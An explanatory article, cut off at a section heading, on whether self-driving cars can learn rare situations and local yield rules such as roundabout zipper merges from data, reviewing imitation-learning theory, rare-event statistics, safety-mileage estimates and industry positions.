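# Can human-level driving be learned from data alone? Rare situations, yield rules and zipper merging in roundabouts

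## What is being asked, and the terms needed

In some roundabouts two lanes narrow to one, and two drivers who reach that point side by side have to settle who goes first. Most people manage this without having practised it, as one driver slows down and the other goes. Whether a self-driving car can learn to do the same from data, without an engineer writing the rule, is a small part of a larger dispute about how machines learn to drive.

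Learned driving systems cope well with ordinary traffic. The dispute concerns rare situations and local rules about who must yield, or let another road user go first ("give way" in British usage). Written law often gives a programmer little to work with here. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (Peng, Zhu and Lenneman, 2022) points out that traffic rules vary by region and frequently just tell drivers to yield and proceed when safe, which leaves open how large a gap is safe. Drivers settle such questions by custom. One such custom is the zipper merge, in which drivers from two lanes take turns where the lanes become one. *Driving in Roundabouts* (Sánchez-García and Araújo) classes driving with others in a roundabout as a special kind of social expertise that people use in everyday activity.

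### From hand-built modules to end-to-end learning

A driving policy is the function that turns what a car senses into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a planned path that a simpler controller follows. The older way to build one is to split the work into modules. One module finds the other vehicles, another predicts where they will go, and a planner, often a set of hand-written rules, picks a path. A programmer who wants the car to yield in the narrowing roundabout can add a rule to the planner.

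An end-to-end system offers no such place to add one. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines such a system as a fully differentiable program that takes in raw sensor data and puts out a plan or control actions. "Differentiable" means that training can trace an error in the final plan back through every stage and adjust all the stages together. According to the survey, separate modules are easier to inspect and debug, but each is optimised for its own goal (a good detection score for the detector, safety and comfort for the planner), and early mistakes accumulate along the chain. An end-to-end system can still have recognisable parts and put out a list of detected vehicles, as long as its engineers train the parts jointly, so the survey warns against equating "end-to-end" with a sealed box.

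Researchers were training neural networks to drive before robotaxis existed. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a three-layer network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a steering direction. It trained on simulated road images, then followed real roads, under certain conditions, on a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's later *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports techniques that let the network learn a road from under five minutes of a human driver's reactions. The races that DARPA, the US defence research agency, began in 2004 drew wide attention to the problem, though no vehicle finished the first course (*Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, 2023). In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, which at first relied on many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another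 for traffic lights (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). NVIDIA revived Pomerleau's idea in 2016 with a deeper network and modern graphics processors. The British company Wayve adopted end-to-end learning in 2017, and Tesla replaced its modular code with it a few years later (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Waymo gradually moved to fewer, larger models. By May 2026 it ran a driverless service, with no human responsible in the car, in eleven cities (Training Data, *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov*, 2026). Most other learned systems on the road are still driver assistance, which a human must supervise at all times.

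### How a policy learns, and how engineers test it

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what human drivers did in recordings. Each moment of a recording pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that the human took in it. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the policy π to minimize the average of ℓ(π(*s*), *a*), where ℓ measures the distance between the policy's action and the human's. The formula has no term for right of way or collisions, so if the trained policy yields, it does so because people in the recordings yielded. Roundabouts can supply many such examples. Peng and colleagues used footage from one streaming camera to extract more than 22,000 decisions by human drivers to take or refuse a gap, 4,000 of them in snow.

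Reinforcement learning trains a driving policy with numerical rewards instead of human examples. The policy acts, its action changes the scene, and it receives a reward. Training favours the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. A designer might award points for progress and deduct many for a collision. Because learning by trial and error involves many mistakes, nearly all of this work takes place in simulation. When the other simulated road users are copies of the policy in training, the method is called self-play. Chen and colleagues caution that simple rewards for progress and for avoiding collisions can encourage risky driving. A policy that forces its way into the single lane without a collision, for instance, scores well.

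Two weaknesses of imitation recur in the research. One is distribution shift, which means that the situations a policy meets in use differ from those it was trained on. This happens when a car is moved to a country with different road markings, but it also happens on familiar roads. People keep near the middle of their lane, so recordings contain few views from half a metre off centre. When a small steering error takes the policy there, its next action is less reliable, and the car drifts further. Researchers counter this by letting the policy drive, recording the situations it reaches, and adding the correct actions for those situations to the training data.

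The other weakness is shortcut learning, also called causal confusion, which means relying on a cue that accompanies the right action in the training data but does not cause it. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), written for the driving-technology supplier Mobileye, gives the example of a policy that stops or goes based on what surrounding drivers do, not on the reason they do it. In a roundabout, such a policy would seem competent until its car was first in line. In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), the head of Tesla's AI team, says that thirty seconds of video and other input come to roughly two billion tokens, the small units into which a network divides its input. The network must reduce these to two tokens, one for the next steering and one for the next acceleration. With so much input and so little output,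 it can easily learn accidental correlations, such as braking because branches are moving.

Which of these faults engineers can find depends on how they test the policy. In an open-loop test, they compare its plan, moment by moment, with what a human did in a recording. The policy never drives, so drift cannot appear. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, in simulation or on the road, and its actions change what it meets next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also uses "open-loop" for replayed traffic, which it likens to stepping into a video where the other cars move but do not respond. This makes replayed traffic unsuitable for testing a zipper merge, in which two drivers respond to each other.

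The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of driving. Each one is called an edge case. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that the tail is more like hay inside a much larger haystack than a needle in one. They describe a motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. If such a scene has probability *p*, a policy that gets it wrong every time adds only something on the order of *p* to the average training error, so training does almost nothing to correct it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be physically clear but turning round may still be the better choice. The narrowing roundabout may be rare in a worldwide collection of recordings even though a particular commuter meets it twice a day.

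### Three senses of "data alone"

People who say that a car can learn to drive from data alone may mean any of three things. *Recordings only* means that the model learns only from recorded human driving. *With simulation* adds simulated practice scored by a reward. *With text* further adds pretraining on text and images before any training on driving. That pretraining data may include a highway code or photographs of fire engines. A vision-language-action model, which is pretrained on images and text and then trained to output driving actions, belongs to this last category.

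Tesla, for instance, says it uses more than recordings. Elluswamy described a simulator that Tesla trains on the same recordings as the policy. The policy takes a situation and produces an action, while the simulator takes a situation and an action and produces the next situation. But someone still has to decide what the simulated car earns points for.

Engineers also supply parts of the system by hand. They draw maps that show where a lane ends, write rules, and choose the terms of the reward. They also write safety checks that reject a finished plan if it breaks a limit. Companies employ remote assistance staff, who work away from the car and answer queries that a driverless car sends about a scene. Both sides of the dispute use such aids. Elluswamy listed maps and navigation among the inputs to Tesla's network, although Tesla does not use high-definition maps as Waymo does.

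The boundary between what a driving system learns from data and what engineers specify by hand is not sharp, as the duty to yield shows. A policy can learn this duty from recordings of people yielding or from a highway code in its pretraining text. Engineers can also add it as a penalty in the reward, a priority marked on a map, or a check that vetoes the plan. A penalty for failing to yield is a written rule in numerical form, even if everything after it is learned. Waymo likewise uses an automated critic to check its cars' driving for faults, including breaches of traffic law, and feeds the results back into training. A car that learned to yield in that way learned from data, but the data had been graded against traffic law.

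### Four senses of "human-level"

The most common measure is crash rate, but it is hard for a passenger to judge. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, according to the figure Peng and colleagues use, so even 100 flawless rides reveal very little, as Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* points out. Only large driverless fleets produce enough miles, and Waymo's 270 million through July 2026 should suffice for a rigorous comparison. Regulators would like newer companies to provide evidence of safety before the deployment that generates it. Crash rate is also an average, so a fleet can have a lower crash rate than human drivers and still fail at the same odd junction every time.

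Drivers can break the law without crashing, and they can obey it and still contribute to a crash. People break traffic rules daily and mostly arrive unharmed. Companies testing automated cars in California filed 105 crash reports for 2019, about one per 27,000 miles. Most of these crashes were minor, so the rate is not directly comparable with the one for police-reported crashes. In most of them, a human driver had hit the automated car from behind or from the side. The automated cars seemed not to be at fault, but on a closer look Peng and colleagues suspected that some had been too cautious and had not driven as other drivers expect. They use the RAND Corporation's word "roadmanship" for the missing quality, which is driving without creating hazards and responding well to those that others create, regardless of who is legally right.

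A third meaning is the ability to handle situations never met before, which is closest to what people mean when they praise human common sense. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task is a good measure when doing that task is the whole aim, but falls short when a system must handle situations its creator did not plan for. It names "Level 5" driving, meaning driving anywhere without a human, as a field where this ability increasingly matters.

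Another question is whether a system can learn to drive with as little practice as a teenager needs. In *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun (2026) observes that seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and asks, "but where are my Level-5 self-driving car and my domestic robot?" He had already drawn the comparison in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). The amount of practice matters because, as Chollet argues, unlimited training data lets developers "buy" any level of skill, which masks how poorly the system generalises.

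The teenager does not start from nothing. By LeCun's own estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the text that trains a large language model. The twenty hours cover only the driving practice, so the fair comparison is with the driving data a machine needs after pretraining. That amount matters a great deal for a rule that holds in one town, because nobody can collect a billion miles there, even if a passenger may not care how many miles a car took to become safe.

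### The two positions

Some people believe that a large enough network, trained on enough driving data, will cover the long tail of rare situations. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes a January 2026 statement by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has "a super long tail of complexity". By May, Tesla's cars had passed that total with driver assistance engaged, but Carscoops noted that customers still had no unsupervised version. This counts against Musk's figure as a forecast, but it is weak evidence against the belief that enough data will work, because Tesla was running driverless taxis in three Texan cities by June and Musk's statement did not specify what crash rate counts as safe.

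The better argument for scale is that nobody can write down what people want from a driver. Elluswamy showed a car that met a giant puddle on a road with a long, clear view. A sensible driver would use the oncoming lane to go round it, but a rule would forbid that. Elluswamy said that driving is full of such small value judgements and that explicit code cannot capture them. Elluswamy also showed a Tesla reversing a long way along a Chinese mountain road to let an oncoming car pass, and said that the software first shipped there with "literally zero China data". A selected clip shows that a behaviour occurs, but not how often it fails. Wayve makes a similar case for one large network. Wayve (2026) reports driving in over 500 cities in one year "zero-shot", meaning without first training on each city.

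Waymo, by contrast, holds that the network needs other components around it. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end designs and found that they did not meet its safety requirements for a fleet as large as its own. He argued that even the best models hallucinate and that a car on the road cannot try again. Waymo therefore adds, among other things, a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physics and traffic law. Waymo's finding about end-to-end designs is based on its own trials, and Axios remarks that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the company with the longest head start.

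Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye object for a different reason: they call scaling necessary but not sufficient, because the benefit of each additional mile shrinks too quickly for rare events. Much of their remedy is still data, but collected less indiscriminately. An automated analyst identifies a type of failure, then finds or generates many more examples of it. LeCun proposes a bigger change, in which a learned model predicts the consequences of actions and a planner searches through possible actions under built-in safety constraints.

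Raquel Urtasun, who founded the self-driving truck company Waabi, belongs to neither camp. She told Observer that even 10 billion miles "is not enough" for a black-box system (*How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks*, 2026). Waabi's system is still end-to-end, but engineers can verify its reasoning, and a realistic simulator provides the dangerous situations. Axios lists the company alongside Tesla and Wayve.

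The labels exaggerate how much the companies differ. Waymo also trains its main network end to end, as Understanding AI explains, and Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Hardly anyone in the industry still defends a planner made entirely of hand-written rules. The companies disagree about how much a system should include besides the learned network, and about whether that network should be divided into components. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer in 2025 that a few large components had worked best so far, but that there was "no consensus yet if it should be one component".

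## Theory: how much data rare situations require

Researchers can partly calculate whether more driving data will eventually cover rare situations. If a situation occurs once in a million seconds of driving, a fleet needs to record a certain amount of driving to encounter it at all, usually more for the system to learn it, and a different amount to prove that the car handles it. Researchers have formulas for each amount, but all of them simplify driving, and much of the disagreement is about whether the simplifications are fair.

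### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

A policy that copies people well can still fail through the drift described earlier. Suppose the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε per step in the situations that human drivers reach, and that a bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the extra penalty over *T* steps can be as high as ε*T*², rather than the roughly ε*T* one might expect. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell restate the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and note that some problems reach a penalty of this order.

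*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that the *T*² arises because the policy cannot recover from a mistake. The first mistake falls on step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t* − 1). If the policy cannot recover at all, it fails at that step and every later one, *T* − *t* + 1 steps in total. Multiplying this number by the probability and summing over all *t* gives roughly ε*T*²/2 expected failed steps when ε*T* is small.

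With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100 (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), the policy makes no mistake in about 90% of runs. In the others it loses 51 steps on average, so the expected loss over all runs is 4.9 steps, below the theorem's ceiling of ε*T*² = 10. If each mistake lost only one step, the expected loss would be ε*T* = 0.1. For a drive of 1,000 steps the ceiling is 1,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out losing every step.

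Ross, Gordon and Bagnell formalized the remedy mentioned earlier, which adds corrected examples from the policy's own driving to the training data, as DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In each round, an expert supplies the corrections and a new policy trains on all the data collected so far. The upper bound on the extra cost becomes roughly *u*ε*T*, where ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches and *u* is the most extra cost one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 1, the bound in the example above is 0.1 instead of 10.

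In driving, *u* varies a great deal from one mistake to another. It is small when the car drifts half a metre, because a good driver steers back within a second or two. But pulling out in front of a car that is already in the roundabout may ruin everything that follows, so *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is then no better than before. The theorem therefore gives a stronger guarantee for lane keeping than for a single bad judgement about who goes first.

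Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. When training used only the person's own laps, extra laps did not reduce falls, because most laps looked alike and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart never fell after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., an imitator often got stuck against obstacles because its expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away and so never showed how to get free. Both learners were simple linear models. These experiments show that an imitator can fail when demonstrations rarely or never include recovery, but they do not measure how often this happens with modern driving networks.

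Strictly speaking, DAgger uses slightly more than recordings, because an expert has to review situations that the policy created. The added data still comes from human driving, though. A person who takes the wheel from a driver assistance system provides a similar correction, at least when the mistake is bad enough to notice.

The ε*T*² bound gave plain behaviour cloning a poor reputation, which later theory has partly repaired. The bound takes ε as given, whereas Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many recorded runs a policy needs. They considered training with the logarithmic loss, log(1/π(*a*|*s*)), which is large when the policy gives a low probability to what the expert did. The probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run then shrinks as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of recorded runs, however long the runs are.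 The policy's extra penalty compared with the expert is at most 8*R*·log(2|Π|/δ)/*n*, where *R* is the largest total penalty possible in a run, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 runs keep the extra penalty below 1% of *R*.

This result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the network can represent the expert's policy. The candidate policies must also share their weights across time steps, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) also stresses. Driving networks normally share weights this way, but human drivers are not consistent, since at the same merge one lets the other car in and another does not. Foster and colleagues prove that with such varied experts, the number of runs may again have to grow with *T*² when penalties add up at every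 step. In the worst case, correcting the policy on its own mistakes does not help.

Other realistic complications make correction valuable again. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suppose that the expert slips at random with probability η at each step and the learner should match the expert without the slips. A learner that has only recordings then needs a number of runs that grows like (1 − η)^(−*T*). For *T* = 100, this factor is about 170 if 5% of actions are slips and about 5 billion if 20% are. If the learner can query the same fallible expert in situations the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only with *T*². Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that querying also helps a network that cannot represent the expert's policy but can represent how good each action is.

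Sriraman and colleagues used arithmetic and language tasks, and Viano and colleagues used standard simulated control problems, so neither group tested a car. But their assumptions suit driving better than the assumption of a flawless expert, because human drivers make mistakes and may perceive things that the car's sensors miss.

Steering raises a further difficulty, because every steering angle is slightly off, so counting mistakes makes little sense. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that if a smooth, deterministic imitator learns only from expert data, its errors can grow exponentially with *T*, even when the effects of small disturbances die out by themselves. An error that grew by 5% per step would be about 130 times larger after 100 steps.

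Two common practices prevent this, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025). If the machine is stable without constant correction, the policy can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time. Driving policies that output a planned path already do something similar. If the machine does need constant correction, engineers can slightly disturb the expert's actions while recording, so that the data include the expert's recoveries. Neither practice requires an expert to review the policy's own driving.

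Compounding error is therefore mainly a reason to record recoveries, and only a weak objection to learning from data. It also concerns situations close to ordinary ones. None of these remedies provides an example of a situation that no car in the fleet has encountered.

### Situations that nobody has recorded

While breaking ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing found a way to estimate the probability of meeting something new, which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a company sorts *n* recorded situations into kinds, and *N*₁ of those kinds occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next situation is of an unseen kind is *N*₁/*n*. The reason is that if one recording is removed at random, the probability that the rest contain no other of its kind is *N*₁/*n*, because *N*₁ of the *n* recordings are the only ones of their kind.

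For example, suppose that 10,000 recorded trips through roundabouts include 60 kinds of event that occur only once each, such as a loose horse or a lorry reversing out of an exit. The estimated chance that the next trip includes a kind of event not yet recorded is 60/10,000, or 0.6%. A car that passes through ten roundabouts a day would meet such an event about every 17 days.

How quickly this figure falls with more data depends on the shape of the tail. A common model is Zipf's law, in which the *i*-th most frequent kind has a probability proportional to *i*^(−β). A collection of *n* recordings then covers roughly the kinds whose probability exceeds 1/*n*, and the remaining kinds together have a probability of about *n*^(−(β − 1)/β). A hundred times more data therefore makes encountering an unseen kind ten times less likely if β = 2, but only 2.5 times less likely if β = 1.25, which gives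 a heavier tail.

Supporters of scale can reply that a policy may handle a situation it has never seen. Elluswamy's clip of the Tesla on a Chinese mountain road would be an example. For this reason, *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026), which draws on videos from the web, separates rarity from difficulty. It writes a model's average error as the sum over patterns *z* of *p*(*z*)·*r*(*z*), where *p* is how often the pattern occurs and *r* is the model's error on it. The Good-Turing estimate is that new kinds of situation arise in 0.6% of roundabout trips. If the policy mishandles one in ten of these kinds, they cause trouble in 0.06% of trips. Only driving tests can measure the share it mishandles.

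The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of situation. Almost every trip is new if a brown horse and a grey one are different kinds, but very few are if both count as obstacles. The estimate holds only when the next situation comes from the same source as the recordings, so it doesn't apply to a country where traffic goes round the other way.

### Proving that a car is safe

A policy may avoid a rare kind of crash long before anyone can prove that it does. If a car crashes with probability *r* per mile, it completes *n* miles without a crash with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*rn*). This probability falls to 5% when *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3. After *n* miles without a crash, we can therefore be 95% confident that the crash rate is below 3/*n* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

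In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. Americans died in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a self-driving car would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Showing that it is 20% safer takes far more miles, because the comparison rests on a small difference between two low rates.

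| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human one (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

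Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, at least when safety is measured by deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. Demonstrating a 5% improvement over human drivers would take 215 billion miles, compared with 11 billion for a 20% improvement. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time and was higher in 1994, at 1.73 per 100 million miles.

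The 400-year estimate assumes a fleet of only a hundred cars. According to a message in the email thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would finish in 14 years. Waymo's 270 million miles through July 2026 already come close to the smallest mileage figure for deaths. In December 2025 the safety researcher Phil Koopman called the RAND report "a dated paper" in the same thread and said that researchers had since explored many limits of such calculations. One obvious limit is that the miles are evidence about a particular version of the software on particular roads. A software update or a new city weakens that evidence by an amount the formula does not include.

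*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects more narrowly that the estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the RAND figures above, because the 275 million miles come from an exact formula and the longer calculations involve dozens of deaths, enough for the bell curve to work reasonably well. The exact method does matter when there are only a few deaths. A single death during the test miles raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

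These limits apply to any car, including one that runs entirely on hand-written rules. They restrict what anyone can prove about human-level safety, not whether a policy can learn it. A local rule takes much less driving to test, because testers can count the situations where it applies instead of miles. If a car yields correctly in 3,000 successive conflicts at narrowing roundabouts, its failure rate there is below one in a thousand with 95% confidence. A small test fleet could run this test in a few months, provided the conflicts are varied and the software stays the same.

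Rarity makes both training and testing harder, a problem that Liu and Feng (2024) call the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. At each training step, the computer uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's weights. If only safety-critical examples contribute to the true gradient and the effects of all the others cancel out on average, leaving the others out of the sum removes their noise without changing the expected result. Liu and Feng prove that, if gradients are about equally large on both sorts of example, keeping everything in makes the variance at least 10^*r* times as large, where the rarity *r* is −log₁₀ *p* and *p* is the probability of a safety-critical example. For *p* = 10⁻⁶, the variance is at least a million times as large, so a batch would need at least a million times as many examples to be equally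 precise.

Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential, but only because *r* is a logarithm. In terms of *p*, the variance grows as 1/*p*. The premise that ordinary examples contribute nothing suits some tasks better than others. Liu and Feng justify it for a model that learns to stage dangerous encounters to test a car. A policy that still has to learn lane keeping learns a great deal from ordinary driving. The premise becomes more plausible once the policy has mastered routine traffic, which is when the long tail matters.

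Liu and Feng's main remedy is to train on more of the rare events, if engineers can find them. An earlier version of their paper (2022) notes that the data must include not only crashes but also near misses in which the car did the right thing. Existing methods for rebalancing data can handle imbalances of up to about a thousand to one, whereas critical events in driving can be rarer than one in a million. Liu and Feng also suggest developing models that reason better and making dangerous situations less frequent. They wrote in 2024 that no driverless car was commercially available. Waymo's driverless service has since shown that the rarity of critical events does not rule out driverless cars, at least for a system with hand-built aids.

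### When common traffic drowns out the rare case

In May 2026 Mobileye published a sharper version of this argument. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that ambiguity in ordinary driving makes rare cases harder to learn than their rarity alone would suggest. Their company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a driving system that competes with purely end-to-end ones, but the derivation is public and short enough to check.

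The theoretical setup is a small network with one hidden layer. Nine in ten training examples are of one common type, for which two answers are equally correct, as when a driver may pass an obstacle on either side. Each recording shows only one of the two answers, chosen as if at random. The remaining tenth consists of many rare cases, each with one correct answer. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which in its simplest form takes one example at a time and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the network's output closer to the recorded answer.

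A rare case with probability *p* appears about *pT* times in *T* training steps. To handle it correctly, the network must move its weights along one particular direction in a space of *d* dimensions. Each appearance pushes the weights the same way, so the signal is proportional to *pT*.

The common examples push too. Their answers vary at random, so the pushes go one way as often as the other, and only a small part of each, about 1/√*d*, falls along the direction that matters for the rare case. Random pushes do not cancel exactly. Like the steps of a drunk, they add up to a distance that grows with the square root of their number, so after *T* steps the noise is about √(*T*/*d*). Dividing signal by noise gives

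*pT* / √(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*).

The network learns the case reliably only when this ratio is at least about 1, which requires

*T* ≳ 1/(*d*·*p*²).

For *p* = 10⁻⁶ and *d* = 10⁴, the result is 10⁸ steps. The case first appears after about a million examples and has appeared about a hundred times by step 10⁸. If each example is one second of driving, 10⁸ examples are about 28,000 hours, which a thousand cars can record in little more than a day. The number of steps grows quickly for rarer cases, as the table shows for *d* = 10⁴.

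| Probability per second | How often a person who drives an hour a day meets it | Examples until it first appears, on average | Steps needed to learn it | Appearances by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | every three days | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | every nine months | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 100 |
| 10⁻⁸ | once in 76 years | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 10,000 |

At 30 miles per hour, 10¹² seconds of driving is about 8 billion miles. This is close to Musk's figure of 10 billion, but only because of the numbers chosen here.

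Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then assume, as above, that the frequencies of rare cases follow Zipf's law. If the network has learned every case down to a certain frequency, its remaining error is the total probability of the rarer ones. That error falls as *T*^(−(β − 1)/(2β)). For β = 2 it falls as *T*^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. For β = 1.25 it falls as *T*^(−0.1), and halving it takes about 1,000 times as much. These exponents are half those in the Good-Turing example. A heavy tail is slow to cover even if the network learns each case at first sight, and ambiguous common examples would square the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error.

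### Testing the premises

To show that real systems improve this slowly, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite "the Chinchilla law", according to which error falls as *T*^(−α) with α below 0.1. With α = 0.1, cutting an error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ would take 10²⁰ times more data. The arithmetic is right, but the exponent is not the one reported for Chinchilla, a language model that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022. Their fitted exponent for data was 0.28, and it applied to the part of the error above a fixed floor. With 0.28, the same improvement would still take about 14 million times more data, but that is several trillion times less than with 0.1.

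In an earlier paper on language models, from 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did report an exponent of 0.095 for data. Their formula had no floor, which makes a curve that levels off look flatter. Both numbers describe the average error in predicting text, so neither measures rare cases on the road. A later section covers the separate exponents that researchers have measured for driving models.

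The network needs 1/(*d*·*p*) appearances of a case, so the penalty exists only for cases rarer than 1/*d*. If *d* were a million instead of ten thousand, the network would need about one appearance of a case with *p* = 10⁻⁶. In the construction, *d* is the number of input dimensions, but nobody has established the equivalent number for a large driving network. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, without proof, that deep networks do worse than their small one because noise compounds from layer to layer.

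Because of its noise term, the bound is best read as an estimate for early training. In the solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, each hidden neuron that handles rare cases is off whenever the input is a common example. A neuron that is off passes no gradient to its incoming weights, so common examples can add noise to those weights only while the neurons are still specializing. That phase may be long, and it may be when the network fails to learn rare cases, but the derivation does not show how long it lasts.

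Engineers can also reduce some of the ambiguity itself. The Mobileye article gives the example of a driver who may take either the main road or an alternate route. Giving the network the planned route as an input, as Tesla does, removes this ambiguity. If better inputs removed nine-tenths of the variance, the required number of steps would fall tenfold. Choices such as whether to let another driver in would remain ambiguous.

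A more effective response is to show the network rare examples more often than they occur on the road. The formula then uses the training frequency, *q*, instead of *p*. Raising a case's frequency from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ cuts the required steps from 10⁸ to 10⁴. This is consistent with Liu and Feng's theorem, and Mobileye's own search tool, Meteor, takes a similar approach. Simulation can also raise *q*. But raising *q* for many kinds of rare case at once is harder, because they have to share the training examples. If 100,000 kinds share half of all training examples equally, each gets a *q* of 5 × 10⁻⁶. That is only five times 10⁻⁶, so the required steps fall by a factor of 25. Someone also has to find the rare examples first, and a network that sees one recording of a loose horse a thousand times may not learn to handle other loose horses.

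*OpenLongTail* (2026) added recorded and synthetic examples of rare situations to the training of Alpamayo R1, a driving model from NVIDIA. In closed-loop tests, two of the resulting versions had no collisions with unusual vehicles, with cyclists or in work zones. At complex intersections, where the difficulty is often judging what another driver intends to do, each still collided in 12.5% of tests.

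The bound also assumes training with plain SGD. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that larger batches change little, because signal and noise grow in the same proportion per example. In principle, a network with the lowest possible training error would get every recorded rare case right, since their construction has room for all of them, and would need only about 1/*p* examples, enough to meet the case once. Most large networks, however, train with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In 2024 experiments on language models, Frederik Kunstner and colleagues found that plain gradient descent learns rare words far more slowly than common ones, and that the gap is much smaller with Adam. The same may not hold for rare driving situations, but the finding is a reason not to apply a bound for plain SGD directly to systems on the road.

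The argument depends most on the premise that rare cases have nothing in common. In the construction, the correct answer for each case may be an independent coin toss, so learning a thousand of them does not help with the next. But many road hazards, such as a fallen ladder, a mattress or a loose horse, call for the same response of slowing down and leaving room. If a hundred such cases, each with probability 10⁻⁶, push the weights in one shared direction, they act like a single case with probability 10⁻⁴, and the requirement again falls from 10⁸ steps to 10⁴. Pretraining on text and images may reveal more of this shared structure, so the argument is strongest against learning from driving recordings alone.

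Rules about who goes first fit the Mobileye premise better than ladders and horses do. The physics of a roundabout does not determine whether entering or circulating traffic has priority, or whether drivers take turns where two lanes become one, so a network cannot infer these rules from experience with other hazards. A national rule is easier to learn than a local custom because every roundabout in the country provides examples of it. A custom that holds at a single junction can be learned only from examples at that junction, unless a sign or road marking indicates it.

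## The duty to yield in law, in logic and in practice

A policy might learn who goes first from recorded drivers, but these drivers follow traffic law only approximately, and the law leaves part of the decision to their judgement. To check whether a policy has learned to yield, one must first define yielding, which is harder than it seems.

### What counts as yielding

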